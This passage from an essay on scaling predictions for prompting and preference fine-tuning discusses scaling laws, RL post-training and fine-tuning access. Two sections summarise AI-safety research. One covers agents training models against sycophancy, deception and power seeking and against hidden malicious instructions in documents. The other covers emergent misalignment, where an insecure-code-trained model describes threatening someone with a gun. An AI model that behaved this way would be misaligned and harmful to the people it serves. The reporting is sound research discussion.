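A better approach is to compare many models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the benchmark scores of 77 public pretrained models from 21 families. Three underlying abilities accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same computation, so model size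 alone is a poor basis for comparing them.

To predict accuracy $Y$ on a new test, Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve of roughly the form

$$Y = \sigma(\beta^\top S + \alpha),$$

where $S$ holds a model's three ability scores, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. They fitted one curve to models without a technique and another to the same models with it. The distance between the curves is the predicted gain.

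A made-up example shows why the shape matters. Suppose a model's ability is a single number $s$, and its accuracy is $\sigma(s-2)$ without a prompt and $\sigma(2s-2)$ with one.

| Ability $s$ | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 3 | 73% | 98% | 25 |

The gain rises and then falls even though the prompt works the same way throughout. A straight line through the first two gains would give 69 points at $s = 3$, nearly three times the actual gain.

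Ruan and colleagues tested their curves by fitting them to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, then predicting the scores of 30 models trained with more. The curves accurately predicted GSM8K scores without chain-of-thought prompting, with it, and with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several reasoned answers. Predictions based on model size or computation were less reliable. As models became more capable, the gain from chain-of-thought grew faster than the gain from voting. A well-chosen set of 12 models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

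This is good evidence that results from small models can predict the gain from a prompt, but the test included only pretrained models. Once developers train models to reason without being asked, the curve for unprompted models no longer applies, so the predicted gain will be too large.

Ruan and colleagues didn't test preference fine-tuning. In principle, someone could prompt a dozen models, fine-tune the same dozen on one set of preferences, and fit a curve for each method and one for the control. The gap between the methods at any level of ability would then be the distance between their curves. This would take much more work than testing a prompt, because each model would need its own well-tuned training run, but I would trust the result much more than a line fitted to two model sizes.

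### How large the errors are

Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing model evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones to test how well results from older models predict those from newer models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve meant to lie above the scores of 98% of post-trained models at each level of pretraining computation. When they fitted the curve to older models and checked it on newer ones, the share of models below it was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation.

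These figures are errors in the share of models below the curve, and the curve's height could be wrong by more than that. Zhang and colleagues also checked newer models only within the range of computation that the older ones covered, so the result provides little evidence about larger models. The curves held steady on four benchmarks, but newer models kept beating the old curve on hard mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Prompting depends most on that ability, so a forecast for prompting may go out of date fairly quickly.

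*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) tested its predictions of benchmark accuracy on models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than any used in the fit, and the average error was below 3 points. That is useful for planning a training run, but an error close to 3 points would be large compared with DPO's whole gain on OLMo 2's nine tests other than AlpacaEval 2, which was between 3.0 and 4.8 points. Some of the error would cancel if the predictions with and without DPO were wrong in the same direction.

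*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests a sensible rule for predicting larger models' results from smaller ones. It fitted a joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning to models from 20M to 680M parameters, leaving out one size at a time, and treats the error on the left-out 680M models as the minimum to expect for anything larger.

The closest study to preference fine-tuning is about reinforcement learning on mathematics. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The share of wrong answers $L$ fell with the amount of training data $D$ as

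$$\log L = -k(N)\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

Here $k$ measures how efficiently a model of size $N$ learns, and $E$ depends on the model's starting point. If $k$ is 0.1, ten times as much data removes about 21% of the errors. Efficiency rises with model size towards a limit, $K_{\max}$, and reaches half of that limit at size $N_0$.

Tan and colleagues fitted the law to models up to 32B and used it to predict the efficiency of the 72B model. The prediction was close, and a law of the same form also fitted Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B. But 72B is only 2.25 times 32B, and the improvement in efficiency was already slowing beyond 32B. The training also had little effect on programming and science questions, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

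These results differ from those of Hou and colleagues, whose larger models gained less and whose scores levelled off early in training while the reward kept rising. One likely reason is that Tan and colleagues checked answers against the correct ones, while Hou and colleagues relied on a reward model that makes mistakes. The studies also measure improvement differently, one as a proportional fall in errors and the other as a gain in points. If the reward is the main reason, the quality of the feedback may matter more than the size of the model. That would make it harder to extrapolate to human preferences, which have no correct answers to check against.

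Small models can also mislead because they are harder to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from 4M to 268M parameters with many combinations of settings. At 4M, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134M. They could see no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also found that extrapolation compounds small errors even when the law is real, and they cite earlier work in which only 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

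If preference fine-tuning is similar, a method that does badly on a small model may just need different settings. This could partly explain why Li found SimPO worst at 1.5B and best at 7B. But larger models aren't always easier to tune. In the AxBench comparison, LoRA worked well on the 2B model and poorly on the larger models, even after a wider search for settings.

### Which training results have carried over

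Chen and colleagues directly tested whether training methods found on small models work on larger ones. They gave AI agents ten problems, such as sycophancy, deception and hallucination, and for each problem an open-weight instruct model of 2B to 7B parameters that showed it. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one GPU, and built on whatever worked. Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each problem to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

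The improvement held on the larger model for all ten problems, on a benchmark the agents had never seen. An audit in which another model held conversations with the trained one gave broadly similar results. This is encouraging, but the larger models can't have exceeded about 33B. Chen and colleagues also worked with 32B and 72B models and the early Opus 4.8, but in those runs the agents searched for new methods from scratch. The runs show that the search works on large models, but they don't test whether a small model's solution would also work on them.

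Only 28% of the methods the agents proposed used preference optimisation, while 56% used supervised fine-tuning. On power seeking, however, 95% of the proposals used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. None of the experiments compared training against prompting the model to behave better.

Results sometimes carried over less easily to a new benchmark than to a larger model. When the agents worked on resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents and had only one benchmark to improve, the winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on it. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Results from one small model on one benchmark may therefore fail to generalise to other benchmarks as well as to larger models.

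After fine-tuning, IFEval scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With 200 test prompts, any one of these falls could be due to chance, but a fall in all ten runs probably isn't. Fine-tuning may therefore fix one behaviour while making a small model somewhat worse at following its prompt. It is unclear whether a frontier system's scores would fall as much.

Other side effects appear mainly in large models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. They used LoRA to train 12 open-weight models on insecure computer code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, the DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the copy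 trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

Only two of the 12 models, the 235B Qwen3 and the 671B DeepSeek-V3.1, showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. A researcher who tested only 8B models would probably have concluded that the training was safe. Size doesn't fully explain the effect, because the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is just as large but showed it in only one run. Models that behaved better at first also deteriorated more, which is a concern for frontier systems with a lot of alignment training.

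This result shows that a side effect can be missing in small models and strong in large ones, but it came from supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so it doesn't show that preference fine-tuning has the same effect. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

### What customers can train

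Access to preference fine-tuning on closed models has narrowed. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, according to its guide to direct preference optimisation. New users can't join, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. A fine-tuned model remains available until OpenAI retires its base model. Tessl, a software company, links the closure to the idea that frontier models need less fine-tuning. That may well be true for many customers, but the closure doesn't show how much fine-tuning improves frontier models.

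Microsoft has also offered fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. *June Fine-Tuning Updates* (AliciaFrame, 2025) announced DPO for the whole GPT-4.1 family on Microsoft's platform. Those models were well behind the frontier by late 2026.

Google still documents preference tuning for newer models. It first offered the service for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and the code example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, so users can tune a recent model but not the most capable one. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* limits training to text and small adapters, with up to 10 million examples, so PRISM's 68,371 ratings would fit. *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, then DPO.

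A Google customer could repeat part of PRISM-X on a Gemini Flash model, comparing the control, a good prompt and pooled preference fine-tuning. That would measure the gains from prompting and fine-tuning on a much newer system. It couldn't show how those gains change with model size, because Google doesn't publish the sizes of these models. The customer also couldn't add a learned soft prompt for each user, because that needs access to the model's internal vectors.

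### How deployed assistants personalise

Kirk and colleagues describe personalisation, typically delivered through the system prompt, as a standard feature of services that hundreds of millions of people use. The widespread use of prompting doesn't show that it satisfies people better than training would, because a company could reasonably choose it for being cheaper and simpler even if training satisfied people slightly more.

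Outsiders can test these features without access to the weights. A researcher could have people compare answers from the same assistant with its memory on and off, without telling them which was which. This would measure the gain from personal information in the prompt on a frontier system, using a profile that its developer had presumably put some effort into. PRISM-X can't measure that gain because it used unoptimised profiles on Llama models, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to do better at the frontier. The test would not measure the gain from preference fine-tuning.

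### A direct test on very large open-weight models

Open-weight models allow both methods at sizes far above 8B. Lambert and colleagues applied DPO to the 405B Llama 3.1, and Schreiber and Goldstein, who work at a university, trained LoRA adapters for the 671B DeepSeek-V3.1. The Qwen3 family would suit a study of size because it includes 8B, 32B and 235B models. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, so its total size exaggerates the difference in computation.

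The training itself would be affordable. With 12 million tokens of preference data, DPO with LoRA on a 671B model would take about $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, even if every parameter were used for every token. A GPU running at $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 34 hours. At a tenth of that speed, training would take about 340 GPU-hours and cost roughly $600 at $1.75 per GPU-hour.

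Memory is a bigger obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill about 1,340 gigabytes, so holding them takes 17 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, before any training. LoRA avoids a second copy for DPO's reference model, because the software can switch the adapter off and use the same weights. Paying participants would cost more than the computation, since a test at three sizes would need either more people than PRISM-X had or longer sessions.

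Such a study should include an unprompted control at every size, which PRISM-X lacked at 70B. DeepSeek-V3.1 could add a second comparison at a fixed size, because both its pretrained and finished versions are available. Applying the same prompt and preference data to each would show how much of the gain from fine-tuning disappears after the developer's own training.
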